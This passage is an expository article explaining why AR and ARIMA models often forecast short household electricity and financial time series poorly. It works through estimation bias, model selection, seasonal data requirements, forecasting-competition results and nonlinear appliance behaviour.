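# Why AR and ARIMA Models Often Forecast Short Household Time Series Poorly

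## AR and ARIMA models, and what household series look like

A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a home's daily electricity use over a year. Autoregressive (AR) models forecast the next value of a series as a weighted sum of its recent values plus a constant. Autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models add past forecast errors to the sum, and can work on the changes in a series instead of its level. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised ARIMA modelling in a 1970 textbook, and forecasters use the models in many fields. OTexts' *Further reading* still recommends the textbook's latest edition.

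Households produce many time series, from electricity and water meters to bank accounts and tax records. A forecast for a single home helps a utility plan supply, a network operator judge how close a local transformer is to its limit, and a family anticipate its bills. Analysts usually fit a separate ARIMA model to each household. When the records are short, these models often forecast worse than one model fitted to all the households together, and sometimes worse than repeating last week's value.

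### The equations

An AR model of order p, written AR(p), has the form

y(t) = c + φ1 y(t−1) + φ2 y(t−2) + … + φp y(t−p) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the value at time t, c is a constant, φ1 to φp are the weights on the last p values, and e(t) is the error, the part of the new value that the past does not explain. The forecaster estimates c and the weights from past data, then makes a forecast by inserting the latest values and setting the unknown e(t) to zero.

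Real meter readings suggest plausible numbers for an example. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, analysed 1,861 daily readings from each of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. In two of the homes, one with middling and one with high consumption, the correlation between one day's use and the next was near 0.5. This correlation of a series with its own past is its autocorrelation, and in an AR(1) model the weight φ1 equals the autocorrelation one step back. Suppose, then, that φ1 is 0.5 and that the home uses 20 kWh on an average day. The constant must be 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10. If the home used 30 kWh yesterday, the forecast for today is

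10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 kWh

To forecast tomorrow's use, the forecaster substitutes today's forecast for the missing reading and gets 10 + 0.5 × 25 = 22.5 kWh. The forecast for the day after that is 21.25 kWh. Each forecast is half as far from the average as the one before. The autocorrelation was only 0.1 to 0.3 in the Erbil home with the lowest consumption. With a weight of 0.2 and an average of 7 kWh, a day of 12 kWh raises the next forecast to just 8 kWh.

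An AR(1) model would nevertheless be too simple for the two homes with the stronger correlation. With a weight of 0.5, the correlation between days a week apart should be 0.5 to the seventh power, or less than 0.01. Neupane found that the correlation stayed near 0.5 for days up to two weeks apart and was still about 0.25 at 60 days. Daily use in these homes jumps around a level that drifts slowly. A forecaster can capture this drift by adding more lags or by using the other two parts of ARIMA.

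One of these is the moving-average term. A moving-average model of order q is

y(t) = μ + e(t) + θ1 e(t−1) + … + θq e(t−q)

In words, the next value is the long-run average μ plus a share of each recent forecast error, plus a new error. If yesterday's use was 5 kWh above the forecast and θ1 is 0.4, today's forecast is 2 kWh above the average. Despite its name, a moving-average model does not average past values of the series.

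The other ingredient is differencing, which replaces each value by its change from the value before:

z(t) = y(t) − y(t−1)

A series that climbs steadily becomes a series of changes around a fixed number. The forecaster can difference a second time if the changes themselves have a trend. An ARIMA(p, d, q) model differences the series d times and then applies p autoregressive and q moving-average terms to the result. For d = 1 the equation is

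z(t) = c + φ1 z(t−1) + … + φp z(t−p) + e(t) + θ1 e(t−1) + … + θq e(t−q)

and the forecast for the series itself is the last observed value plus the forecast change.

The ARIMA(0, 1, 1) model shows how the parts work together when the level of a series drifts. Without a constant, its forecast is the last value plus θ1 times the last error. Since the last value equals the last forecast plus the last error, the new forecast equals the old one plus (1 + θ1) times the error, a rule known as simple exponential smoothing. If θ1 = −0.8, the old forecast was 20 kWh and the outcome was 30 kWh, the new forecast is 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 kWh. A single unusual day moves the forecast a little, and a lasting change moves it to the new level over several weeks.

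Seasonal ARIMA adds terms for a repeating cycle of m steps: m is 7 for the weekly cycle in daily data and 12 for the yearly cycle in monthly data. A seasonal difference subtracts the value one full cycle back, y(t) − y(t−m). The general equation is compact if B stands for a shift of one step back, so that B y(t) = y(t−1):

Φ(Bᵐ) φ(B) (1 − Bᵐ)ᴰ (1 − B)ᵈ y(t) = c + Θ(Bᵐ) θ(B) e(t)

The lower-case φ(B) and θ(B) collect the ordinary autoregressive and moving-average terms. The capitals Φ and Θ collect P and Q further terms of the same two kinds at lags m, 2m and so on, and D counts the seasonal differences. With one ordinary weight φ1, one seasonal weight Φ1, a weekly cycle and no differencing, it multiplies out to

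y(t) = c + φ1 y(t−1) + Φ1 y(t−7) − φ1Φ1 y(t−8) + e(t)

so the forecast draws on yesterday and on the same weekday last week, with a correction for the overlap between them.

The seasonal-naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so it has no coefficients to estimate. *Short Term Load Forecasting* (Jacob, 2020) uses it as a benchmark for household electricity under the name "Last Week" and treats it as a degenerate AR model. It is also a special case of seasonal ARIMA, with D = 1 and no other terms. If an ARIMA model forecasts less accurately than this special case, there is reason to examine how the forecaster chose and estimated the other terms.

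### What the models assume

Four assumptions underlie these equations, and a household can violate any one of them while satisfying the rest.

1. The next value depends linearly on past values and past errors. An extra 10 kWh yesterday shifts the forecast by the same amount in a home that normally uses 5 kWh as in one that normally uses 50, if the two have the same weights.
2. The coefficients do not change. The same weights hold before and after a child is born or a lodger moves in.
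3. After differencing, the series is stationary: its mean, its variance and its autocorrelations stay the same over time.
4. The errors are uncorrelated with one another and have constant variance, so a quiet August is as hard to forecast as a busy December.

Many textbooks also assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The point forecast doesn't need this assumption, because it estimates the average next value given the past, which only requires that the errors average zero whatever the past values were. (If the errors are merely uncorrelated, the forecast is still the best linear one, but a nonlinear one may be better.) The usual prediction intervals do need normality, because a 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the error. For the home with a forecast of 8 kWh, an error standard deviation of 5 kWh gives an interval that starts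 at −1.8 kWh, even though electricity use can't be negative.

Such intervals also tend to be too narrow. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) explains that the standard formulas count only the random error in each new value and leave out uncertainty about the estimated coefficients, the number of terms, and whether the model was right.

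Taking logarithms is sometimes an easy way to fix a violation of the constant-variance assumption, because it shrinks large swings more than small ones. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008) did this for one of the four example series in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* before fitting an ARIMA model. However, the logarithm is undefined for a day with zero consumption.

### Choosing the number of terms

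Box and Jenkins proposed a cycle of three steps. The first is identification, in which the forecaster plots the series, differences it until its level looks steady, and chooses p and q from two charts. One chart shows the autocorrelation at each lag, which drops to zero after lag q in a pure moving-average series. The other shows the partial autocorrelation, which is the correlation between two values after accounting for the values between them. It drops to zero after lag p in a pure AR series. In the Erbil homes, most of the partial autocorrelation was in the first three lags, so AR(3) would be a natural starting point. In the second step, the forecaster estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood or least squares. In the third, the forecaster checks the residuals, which are the fitted model's errors on past data, and returns to identification if they are still correlated.

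The bars in charts from real data never drop exactly to zero, so the forecaster has to judge which ones are noise. For a series of T values, bars within about ±1.96/√T are customarily treated as noise. That band is ±0.05 for the 1,861 readings of an Erbil home. For a series of 50 it is ±0.28, wide enough that nearly all the autocorrelation in the home with the lowest consumption would be treated as noise.

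A person can work through these steps for ten series but hardly for ten thousand. Hyndman and Khandakar automated them in auto.arima, a function for the statistical language R. It settles the differencing by statistical tests. One test of whether the seasonal pattern is stable decides on a seasonal difference, and then repeated KPSS tests, which start from the presumption that the series needs no further differencing, determine d. The function chooses the remaining orders by minimising Akaike's information criterion,

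AIC = −2 log L + 2(p + q + P + Q + k)

where L is the likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the past, and k is 1 if the model has a constant and 0 otherwise. Each extra term must improve the fit by enough to pay for its penalty.

Fitting every candidate would take too long, since Hyndman and Khandakar count 480 possible models even with p and q no higher than 3 and P and Q no higher than 1. The function therefore fits four starting models, keeps the best, and tries up to 17 variations on it, most of which raise or lower one or two orders by one. It moves to any variation with a lower AIC and stops when no variation has one. *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series*, the package manual for a newer R implementation, lists the AICc first among the implementation's criteria; the AICc is a version of the AIC with a heavier penalty in small samples.

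The auto.arima search always returns a model, because its starting candidates include one with no autoregressive or moving-average terms. Getting a model for a household's series is therefore no evidence that ARIMA suits it. On very short series, the function tends to choose a model with few or no parameters. *Forecasting very short time series*, a textbook section, reports that it chose models with at most one parameter for 127 of 144 series with fewer than 20 observations.

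### Household series and the meaning of "short"

Smart meters supply the most detailed household records. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues, 2026) describes two data sets. The Low Carbon London trial recorded 5,561 homes every half hour over 829 days, and Pecan Street has readings every 15 minutes from 73 American homes. The London homes use more energy in winter, and the American homes use more in summer. The American homes also differ more from one another, with hourly peaks above 10 kWh, compared with about 3 kWh in London.

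A single home's electricity use is much less regular than the totals that utilities traditionally forecast. Jacob plots the same week for one household, for groups of households and for all households together, and larger groups give smoother curves. In Erbil, most daily readings lay between 5 and 50 kWh, but the highest reached 178 kWh, and 24 of the 38 homes had at least one day below 1 kWh. Neupane found a weak weekly cycle in the Erbil data, with Fridays about 6% above average, and a strong yearly one, with January 27% above average and July 22% below.

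Some meter readings are missing. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) covers 2023 and 2024 at 15-minute intervals, and 1,820 of its meters, the majority, have readings for at least 95% of the time steps. When an AR(p) model is fitted by least squares, a single missing reading makes all p + 1 equations that contain it unusable.

Financial records are sparser. Three years of monthly spending give 36 values, and a family that answers a yearly income survey 15 times gives 15. Whether a series is short depends on how many values it has relative to the number of parameters in the model and the length of the cycles in the data.

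| Record for one household | Values | Weekly cycles | Yearly cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hourly electricity, two weeks | 672 | 2 | less than 0.1 |
| Half-hourly electricity, 829 days (full span of the London trial) | 39,792 | 118 | 2.3 |
| Daily electricity, Erbil | 1,861 | 266 | 5.1 |
| Monthly spending, three years | 36 | none visible | 3 |
| Yearly income, 15 years | 15 | none visible | none visible |

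Two weeks of half-hourly readings, for example, contain 672 observations but only two for each of the 336 half-hours in a week. A forecaster estimating a home's typical reading at 7 p.m. on Tuesdays has just two observations to use, and one may be atypical because of an event such as a birthday. According to R-bloggers' *Seasonal decomposition of short time series* (2018), separating a seasonal pattern from noise requires at least two observations per season, unless the forecaster assumes that the pattern is smooth. A seasonal pattern also usually takes up m − 1 degrees of freedom, in effect m − 1 free parameters, according to Hyndsight's *Fitting models to short time series*. For a weekly pattern, that is 6 in daily data and 335 in half-hourly data.

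Seasonal ARIMA can avoid estimating all 335, since a seasonal difference or a single seasonal weight covers the whole cycle. But each forecast then relies on one or two noisy readings from previous weeks. The standard equation also allows only one cycle length, while half-hourly data have a daily cycle of 48 steps inside the weekly one. Many forecasters therefore subtract a typical weekly profile first and model what is left. *Wasserstein Exponential Smoothing for Distributional Time Series Forecasting* (2026) does this for ten London homes with 524 to 816 days of readings each. The profile comes from the first 120 days, so each of its 336 averages uses about 17 readings.

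Because of this arithmetic, no fixed minimum length works for every series. The software company SAS advises at least 30 observations in its *ARIMA Procedure*. *Forecasting very short time series* finds no justification for that number. It says the only theoretical limit is having more observations than parameters, though in practice a forecaster usually needs substantially more. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, also warn that the bare minimum may not be enough to estimate the seasonal pattern adequately, because the amount of extra data needed depends on the noise. Household series are noisy, so a length that would be long enough for a city's total demand can be too short for a single household.

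### One model per household or one for all, and how to score them

A local model is fitted to one household's series alone, so giving each of 38 homes its own AR(3) model requires 38 × 4 = 152 coefficients. A pooled model, also called a global model, is fitted to the series of many households at once, so a pooled AR(3) has 4 coefficients in total. Because homes differ in scale, forecasters often standardise each series before pooling, as Neupane did in Erbil, where median use ranged from about 7 to 36 kWh a day.

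Partial pooling lies between the two. The forecaster estimates each household's coefficients separately and then pulls them towards the group average:

adjusted φ = w × (household's own φ) + (1 − w) × (group average φ)

If a household's own estimate is 0.2, the group average is 0.5 and w = 0.4, the adjusted weight is 0.38. The share w should rise with the length of the household's record and with how much households' true coefficients differ (heterogeneity).

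Comparing the results requires a measure of error. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) averages the squared differences between outcome y(t) and forecast ŷ(t) over n forecasts:

MSFE = (1/n) Σ [y(t) − ŷ(t)]²

Squaring the errors gives large misses great influence. One miss of 20 kWh counts as much as 400 misses of 1 kWh, so a few exceptional days can determine which model has the lowest MSFE. The MSFE also depends on the size of the household, which makes averages across homes hard to interpret.

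Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to compare series of different sizes:

MASE = (average of |y(t) − ŷ(t)| over the forecasts) ÷ (average of |y(t) − y(t−1)| over the past data)

The denominator is the error of a naive rule that repeats the previous value. If a model misses by 4 kWh on average and the naive rule missed by 5 kWh on past data, the MASE is 0.8. For data with a cycle of length m, many studies instead use the seasonal-naive error, |y(t) − y(t−m)|, so MASE values from different studies are not always comparable. Percentage errors, a common alternative to MASE, become infinite when the outcome is zero, as it was on 90 house-days in Erbil.

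MASE divides a model's error by the naive rule's error in an earlier period, so a model can score below 1 without beating the naive rule over the test days. The test period in Erbil was somewhat calmer than the years before it, which lowers every model's MASE. The two measures can also rank models differently, because predicting the mean of the possible outcomes minimises squared error, while predicting the median minimises absolute error. Daily household use has a long upper tail that pulls the mean above the median. An ARIMA model is designed to predict the mean, so a MASE comparison puts it at some disadvantage against a model trained to predict the median.

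There are three main explanations for why ARIMA models forecast short household series poorly. The first is that each household has too few observations, so estimation error, the forecast error that comes from estimating coefficients on limited data, outweighs the benefit of including those coefficients. The second is misspecification, which means that the model's linear form doesn't match how households behave. This would make the forecasts worse even with unlimited data. The third is that household series contain so little predictable movement that no model can forecast them well, and ARIMA does only slightly worse than the alternatives.

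## First explanation: each household supplies too few observations

Even if an AR(1) model has exactly the right form for a household, the forecaster has to estimate the weight and the constant from that household's own record. With only a few dozen values, the estimates can be so inaccurate that a cruder forecast does better.

### Bias in the estimated weight

Least squares tends to underestimate a positive φ in a short series. Kendall (1954), in *Note on Bias in the Estimation of Autocorrelation*, and Marriott and Pope (1954), in *Bias in the Estimation of Autocorrelations*, studied the problem in consecutive articles in the journal Biometrika. When the forecaster estimates the mean from the same T observations, the average error in the estimate of φ is about

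−(1 + 3φ)/T

If the true φ is 0.6 and T is 20, the bias is −2.8/20 = −0.14, so the average estimate is 0.46. Estimates also vary between samples, with a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/T) = 0.18. Roughly a third of such records would give an estimate below 0.28 or above 0.64.

Over half of the bias in this example arises because the forecaster measures each value from the record's own average. These deviations add up to zero, so values above the average must be offset by values below it. As a result, even pure noise has an estimated autocorrelation of about −1/T on average. If a home's use stayed high for most of a 20-day record, the high days also raised the average, so the record looks less persistent than the home was. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) gives the bias with a known mean as only about −2φ/T, which is −0.06 in this example.

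The bias makes forecasts return to the average too quickly. After a day 10 kWh above average, the correct forecast is 6 kWh above average for the next day and 2.2 kWh above average for three days later. With a weight of 0.46, the forecasts are 4.6 and 1.0 kWh above average.

Removing the bias doesn't solve the problem, because the corrected estimates vary more. In *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020) simulated 10,000 series for each of 191 true weights between −0.95 and 0.95, and fitted a curve that converts an estimated weight into a corrected one. With 15 observations, the correction reduced the average bias of the maximum likelihood estimate from −0.080 to −0.0015, but raised the root mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.286. With 30 observations, the error rose only from 0.171 to 0.174. These averages count negative and positive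 weights equally. The correction may do somewhat better for households, because their weights are more typically positive and the bias is larger for positive weights.

The correction curve also shows how little information 15 observations provide. It turns any estimate above 0.5 into a value close to 1, and a series with a weight of 1 has no fixed level to return to.

### When a lag is worth including

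A short derivation gives the effect of estimation error on the forecast. It is easiest to write the AR(1) model in terms of distances from the average:

y(t) = m + φ [y(t−1) − ȳ] + e(t)

where ȳ is the average of the past values and m is the expected value after an average day. The error of the forecast for time T + 1 has three parts:

1. The new random error e(T+1) has variance σ².
2. The error in the estimate of m has variance σ²/T, like the error of any average of T independent values.
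3. The error in the estimate of φ matters in proportion to the distance of the last value from the average. The estimate has variance (1 − φ²)/T and the series has variance σ²/(1 − φ²), so their product contributes σ²/T.

These parts are roughly uncorrelated, so the MSFE is about σ²(1 + 2/T). Each further lag adds another σ²/T, which gives, for an AR(p) model with a constant,

MSFE ≈ σ² (1 + (p + 1)/T)

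In a home where σ is 5 kWh, an AR(3) model fitted to 20 observations has an MSFE of 25 × 1.2 = 30, or a typical error of 5.5 kWh. An AR(7) model, which uses data from the same weekday last week, has an MSFE of 35 and a typical error of 5.9 kWh. The formula leaves out terms in 1/T², which matter when T is small. The squared bias alone adds about 0.03σ² to the MSFE of an AR(1) forecast with φ = 0.6 and T = 20.

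The simplest alternative is to leave out the lag and forecast the average of the past values. The MSFE is then about

σ² (1 + 1/T)/(1 − φ²)

Dividing by 1 − φ² accounts for the information lost by ignoring yesterday's value. When φ is positive, the average of T values estimates the mean less precisely, but its error tends to have the same sign as the next value's distance from the mean. To a first approximation, these two effects cancel. Setting the two MSFEs equal gives φ² = 1/(T + 2), so the lag improves the forecast only if |φ| > 1/√(T + 2).

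| Observations (T) | Smallest φ at which the lag helps | Rise in MSFE from including the lag if φ = 0 | Fall in MSFE from including the lag if φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 9.1% | 30% |
| 15 | 0.24 | 6.3% | 32% |
| 20 | 0.21 | 4.8% | 33% |
| 36 | 0.16 | 2.7% | 34% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 2.0% | 35% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 36% |

With 20 readings (T = 20), estimating a lag whose true weight φ is 0.1 or 0.2 does not improve the forecast, even though the lag has a real effect. Estimating it clearly helps when φ = 0.6, since the MSFE is 1.10σ² with the lag and 1.64σ² without it. The Erbil home with the lowest consumption had an autocorrelation of 0.1 to 0.3, so with 20 readings an AR(1) model would have done about as well as the plain average. With Neupane's 1,861 readings, including even a lag with a weight of 0.03 would improve the forecast.

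These figures also limit how much scarce data can explain. One unnecessary lag raises the MSFE by less than 5% at T = 20, so if ARIMA does much worse than a simple rule on a record of that length, the forecaster has probably estimated many more coefficients or chosen the wrong kind of model.

### Errors in choosing the model

The calculation above assumes that the forecaster knows the right order, but in practice they choose it from the same short record. With 20 values, the usual noise band for autocorrelations is ±0.44. When the true weight is 0.6, the estimated autocorrelation averages only 0.46, so in nearly half of such records it would fall inside the band and the forecaster would treat a very useful lag as noise.

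Mistakes about differencing can increase forecast error even more. The KPSS test assumes that a series needs no further differencing, and a short record seldom contains enough evidence to reject that assumption. The Dickey–Fuller test, a common alternative, starts by assuming that differencing is needed, so with a short record it can lead to unnecessary differencing. Both tests have to distinguish a slowly reverting series from one that wanders freely, which is difficult with few observations. At T = 20, a true weight of 0.9 gives an average estimate of only about 0.72.

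If a forecaster differences a stationary AR(1) series and adds no other terms, the forecast repeats the last value. Its MSFE is 2σ²/(1 + φ). For φ = 0.2 that is 1.67σ², about 67% more than the MSFE of the AR(1) model and 60% more than that of the plain average. A moving-average term with a weight near −1 would remove nearly all of this extra error, but the forecaster has to estimate that weight from the same few values.

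The AICc is a partial cure for choosing too many terms. The ordinary AIC has a simple rationale: estimating K parameters makes the fitted errors look too small by a factor of about 1 − K/T, and makes future errors larger by a factor of about 1 + K/T. The gap is about 2K/T, and the AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter corrects for it. This makes the criterion a substitute for testing on held-out data, which is useful because, as Hyndsight points out, a short series has no observations to spare for a test. However, the approximation breaks down when K is a sizeable fraction of T. Hurvich and Tsai (1989), in *Regression and Time Series Model Selection in Small Samples*, derived a correction for regressions and autoregressions. *Model Evidence*, a unit of a statistics course, gives the corrected penalty as

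2K × T/(T − K − 1)

Here K counts every estimated parameter, including the constant and the error variance. For T = 20, the AICc raises the penalty on an AR(1) model from 6 to 7.5 and on an AR(5) model from 14 to 23.3. When the true model has a finite number of terms, Hurvich and Tsai found that the AICc led to better choices of order than any other criterion that is efficient in large samples. *A Corrected Akaike Information Criterion for Vector Autoregressive Model Selection* (Hurvich and Tsai, 1993) reports a similar advantage over the AIC for models that forecast several series jointly.

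A heavier penalty also leads forecasters to reject more of the lags that would help. By a rough calculation, when a forecaster chooses between the plain average and an AR(1) model at T = 20, the AIC favours the lag if its estimated weight is beyond about ±0.31, while the AICc requires about ±0.36. Using the AICc instead of the AIC reduces the share of records in which the forecaster adds a useless lag from about 18% to 12% when the true weight is zero, but raises the share in which the forecaster omits the lag from about 20% to 30% when the true weight is 0.6. The AICc also cannot determine whether to difference the series, because the likelihoods of a differenced and an undifferenced model refer to different data.

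Hyndman tried auto.arima on 144 very short series, and for 32 of them the function selected a model with no coefficients. Hyndsight describes these models as random walks, whose forecast is the last observed value. If auto.arima selected such a model for a household's meter readings, the ARIMA forecast would be the same as the naive forecast.

### Seasonal terms

A repeating cycle increases the need for data. Hyndman and Kostenko considered the bare minimum for three kinds of seasonal model: regression, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. Since a model needs more observations than parameters, and differencing uses up d + mD observations before estimation begins, the minimum for seasonal ARIMA is

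p + q + P + Q + d + mD + 1

The table shows this count for a typical model of each kind. Its ARIMA model has one ordinary and one seasonal difference, plus one ordinary and one seasonal moving-average term.

| Model | Minimum | Daily data, weekly cycle | Monthly data, yearly cycle | Half-hourly data, weekly cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with a trend and a seasonal pattern | m + 2 | 9 | 14 | 338 |
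| Exponential smoothing with a trend and a seasonal pattern | m + 5 | 12 | 17 | 341 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | m + 4 | 11 | 16 | 340 |

With fewer than the minimum number of observations, the margins of error for the seasonal estimates are infinite, according to the issue summary in Foresight (2007), which published Hyndman and Kostenko's article. At the minimum, they are still very large. A regression with one more observation than coefficients has a 95% margin of error of 12.7 standard errors on either side of an estimate, compared with about 2 in a long series.

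A series may need to be much longer than the minimum to be useful. In the Erbil data, Fridays were about 6% above average and the other days about 1% below. If a home's daily use otherwise varies randomly with a standard deviation σ of 25% of its mean, a separate average for each day of the week has an MSFE of σ²(1 + 1/w) after w weeks. One overall average has an MSFE of σ²(1 + 1/(7w)) plus the variance of the weekly pattern, about 0.01σ². The separate averages forecast better only after about 89 weeks. With four weeks of data, their MSFE would be about 20% higher than the overall average's, even though the Friday effect is real.

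Seasonal differencing has its own drawbacks. If the weekly pattern is stable and the rest is noise, repeating last week's value has an MSFE of 2σ², because the forecast error includes both last week's noise and this week's. Seasonal differencing also shortens the record, from 28 daily readings to 21, or from 36 monthly values to 24. Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, concluded that forecasters practically never have enough data to choose the seasonal orders with reasonable confidence.

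Hyndsight recommends Fourier terms, which are sine and cosine waves, for a smooth cycle that is long relative to the record. One pair of waves takes two coefficients, compared with 11 for a separate level in each month. Using fewer coefficients helps when modelling a gradual rise in electricity use towards January, but a single pair would fit a sharp Friday peak badly.

### What the forecasting competitions found

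Forecasters saw these problems in practice before many of them accepted the explanation. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series and found that simple exponential smoothing was more accurate than ARIMA models chosen by the Box–Jenkins method. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* recounts the hostile discussion at the Royal Statistical Society, where Chris Chatfield suggested that Makridakis and Hibon were more skilled with simple procedures than with Box–Jenkins. A few years earlier, Maurice Priestley had argued that an adequate Box–Jenkins model gives optimal forecasts, so averaging them with others should help only if the model was inadequate. His argument holds when the forecaster knows the model and its coefficients, but when the coefficients are estimated, even the correct model can forecast less accurately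 than a simpler one, as the break-even calculation shows.

Makridakis answered the charge of incompetence with an open competition, later known as M1, in which specialists ran their own methods. It had 1,001 series from business, economics and demography, with 9 to 132 observations each. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, reported that Box–Jenkins modelling took over an hour per series, so its specialists forecast only 111 of them. On those series, Box–Jenkins ranked on average 0.09 places worse among the 24 methods than simple smoothing on seasonally adjusted data. This difference was too small to be statistically significant; the threshold was 0.36.

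Simple exponential smoothing is an ARIMA(0, 1, 1) model, so the ARIMA family always includes a model at least as suitable. If searching the whole family produces forecasts no better than always using simple exponential smoothing, the likely causes are errors in choosing and estimating the model, or changes in the series after the model was fitted.

In a 1997 study, Makridakis and Hibon looked for the step in the Box–Jenkins method that made its forecasts inaccurate. They first established that an automatic Box–Jenkins program was about as accurate as the human specialists on the 111 series, and then applied it to all 1,001. Seasonally adjusting the data before modelling helped slightly, as did taking logarithms, but the treatment of trends mattered most. Differencing can lead to forecasts that extend a recent trend indefinitely, and all four ways of damping the trend that they tried gave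 more accurate forecasts than differencing. With seasonally adjusted data, using an AR(1), AR(2) or ARMA(1, 1) model (one lag and one past error, without differencing) for every series was at least as accurate as choosing the orders by the Box–Jenkins method.

Software has since improved. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) applied modern versions of several methods, including auto.arima, to the data from M1 and two later competitions, M3 and M4. M3 had 3,003 series with 14 to 126 observations. Its organisers required at least 14 values for yearly series, 16 for quarterly and 48 for monthly, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. M4 had 100,000 series, including weekly, daily and hourly data. In the table, MAPE is the mean absolute percentage error, and lower values are better for both measures.

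| Method | M1 MAPE | M1 MASE | M3 MAPE | M3 MASE | M4 MAPE | M4 MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (auto.arima) | 18.9 | 1.38 | 19.8 | 1.18 | 15.2 | 1.24 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 17.7 | 1.35 | 18.7 | 1.16 | 15.6 | 1.27 |
| Average of these two forecasts | 17.4 | 1.32 | 18.7 | 1.13 | 14.9 | 1.22 |
| Theta (average of a linear trend and simple smoothing with a drift) | 20.3 | 1.41 | 17.9 | 1.16 | 14.7 | 1.30 |
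| Simple smoothing, seasonally adjusted | 17.0 | 1.46 | 19.2 | 1.31 | 15.2 | 1.41 |
| Last value, seasonally adjusted | 17.7 | 1.52 | 22.3 | 1.40 | 16.0 | 1.44 |

Modern ARIMA is more accurate than simple smoothing on all three data sets when measured by MASE. When measured by MAPE, it is less accurate on M1 and M3 and equally accurate on M4, and on M1 it is even less accurate than repeating the last value. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos attribute ARIMA's recovery to better algorithms for choosing the model. This suggests that much of the early deficit came from model selection, and that careful automatic selection can remove most of it on series of this length.

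Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos report that nominal 95% prediction intervals from automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing models covered as few as 76.8% of outcomes on the M1 and M3 data. They think the largest cause of this shortfall is probably uncertainty about the model itself. Coefficient error seems to have been a smaller problem. For an AR(1) model with 20 observations, errors in the two coefficients would reduce coverage only to about 94%, or a little less if the forecaster also has to estimate σ.

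The competition series were mostly business and economic data generated by unknown processes, so we can't tell from them whether a model failed because its form was wrong or because the record was short. Simulations with 18 observations per series can hold the form fixed.

### Remedies that use only the household's own data

A forecaster can reduce these losses without fitting one model to many households, most easily by fixing a low order in advance. Always using an AR(1) model avoids the selection step, and at T = 20 its MSFE is at most about 5% higher than that of the plain average. Makridakis and Hibon's results support this choice for seasonally adjusted data.

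Shrinkage is a more gradual remedy. Instead of keeping or dropping the lag, the forecaster multiplies its estimated weight by a number s between 0 and 1. If the estimate is unbiased, the best value is

s = φ² / (φ² + (1 − φ²)/T)

At T = 20, s is 0.45 for a true weight of 0.2 and 0.92 for a true weight of 0.6. The LASSO, a regression method, applies the same idea to many lags by shrinking their coefficients and setting some to exactly zero. Hyndsight notes that the LASSO can fit a model with more parameters than observations.

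Averaging forecasts often has a similar effect. The average of an AR(1) forecast and the household's mean equals an AR(1) forecast with s = 0.5. For T = 20 and φ = 0.2, its MSFE is about 1.07σ², slightly better than either forecast alone. For φ = 0.6, it is about 1.22σ², which is worse than the AR(1) model's 1.10σ² but much better than the mean's 1.64σ². Averaging therefore limits the error when a forecaster can't tell whether the lag is weak or strong. In the competitions, the average of the ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts also had a lower MASE than either method alone on all three data sets.

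None of these remedies provides a good value for s, because a good value depends on the true φ, and 20 observations are barely enough to distinguish a φ of 0.2 from one of 0.6. Records from similar households can narrow the range of plausible φ values, which is the basic argument for partial pooling.

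## Second explanation: household behaviour is not linear

Longer records and data from similar households both reduce estimation error, but neither helps if the equation has the wrong form. More data then only bring a linear model closer to the best straight-line fit to a nonlinear relationship. *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) makes this case against ARIMA models of electricity use. A weighted sum of past values and errors can't reproduce an evening peak that climbs steeply as thermostats switch on, and changing habits or uneven variance make the forecasts worse. The objection is stronger for one home than for a city. *A SARIMAX coupled modelling applied to individual load curves intraday forecasting* (2012) attributes the strong irregularity of individual customers' use to human behaviour, and warns against applying methods for large groups to individuals.

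### Where the assumptions fail

Most appliances are either on or off, and many run for a typical length of time. *Data-Driven Load Modeling and Forecasting of Residential Appliances* (2018) therefore describes an appliance as a sequence of states, each with its own distribution of durations. This behaviour breaks the linearity assumption of AR models. For example, a machine might use 1 kWh an hour and always stop after two hours. Suppose an AR(2) model correctly forecasts 0 kWh after two idle hours, 1 kWh after the first hour of a run, and 0 kWh after the first idle hour following a run. Its weights then add up to a forecast of 1 kWh after two hours of running, when the correct forecast is 0 kWh.

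The chance that someone switches an appliance on also changes over the day, so constant coefficients fit poorly. In *Interleaved Factorial Non-Homogeneous Hidden Markov Models for Energy Disaggregation*, Zhong, Goddard and Sutton (2014) let this chance vary by time of day and allowed at most one appliance to switch at a time. In data from 251 English households, their model estimated the energy used by individual appliances more accurately than a model without these two features.

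Absences, which may explain the near-zero days in many Erbil homes, cause a different error. Suppose the family in the earlier home, with an average of 20 kWh and a weight of 0.5 on yesterday's use, goes away and use drops to 1 kWh. The AR(1) forecast for the next day is 10.5 kWh. It stays there throughout a two-week trip, at about ten times the actual use, and through the day the family comes home and uses 20 kWh. During an absence the right weight is close to 1, although 0.5 may suit ordinary days.

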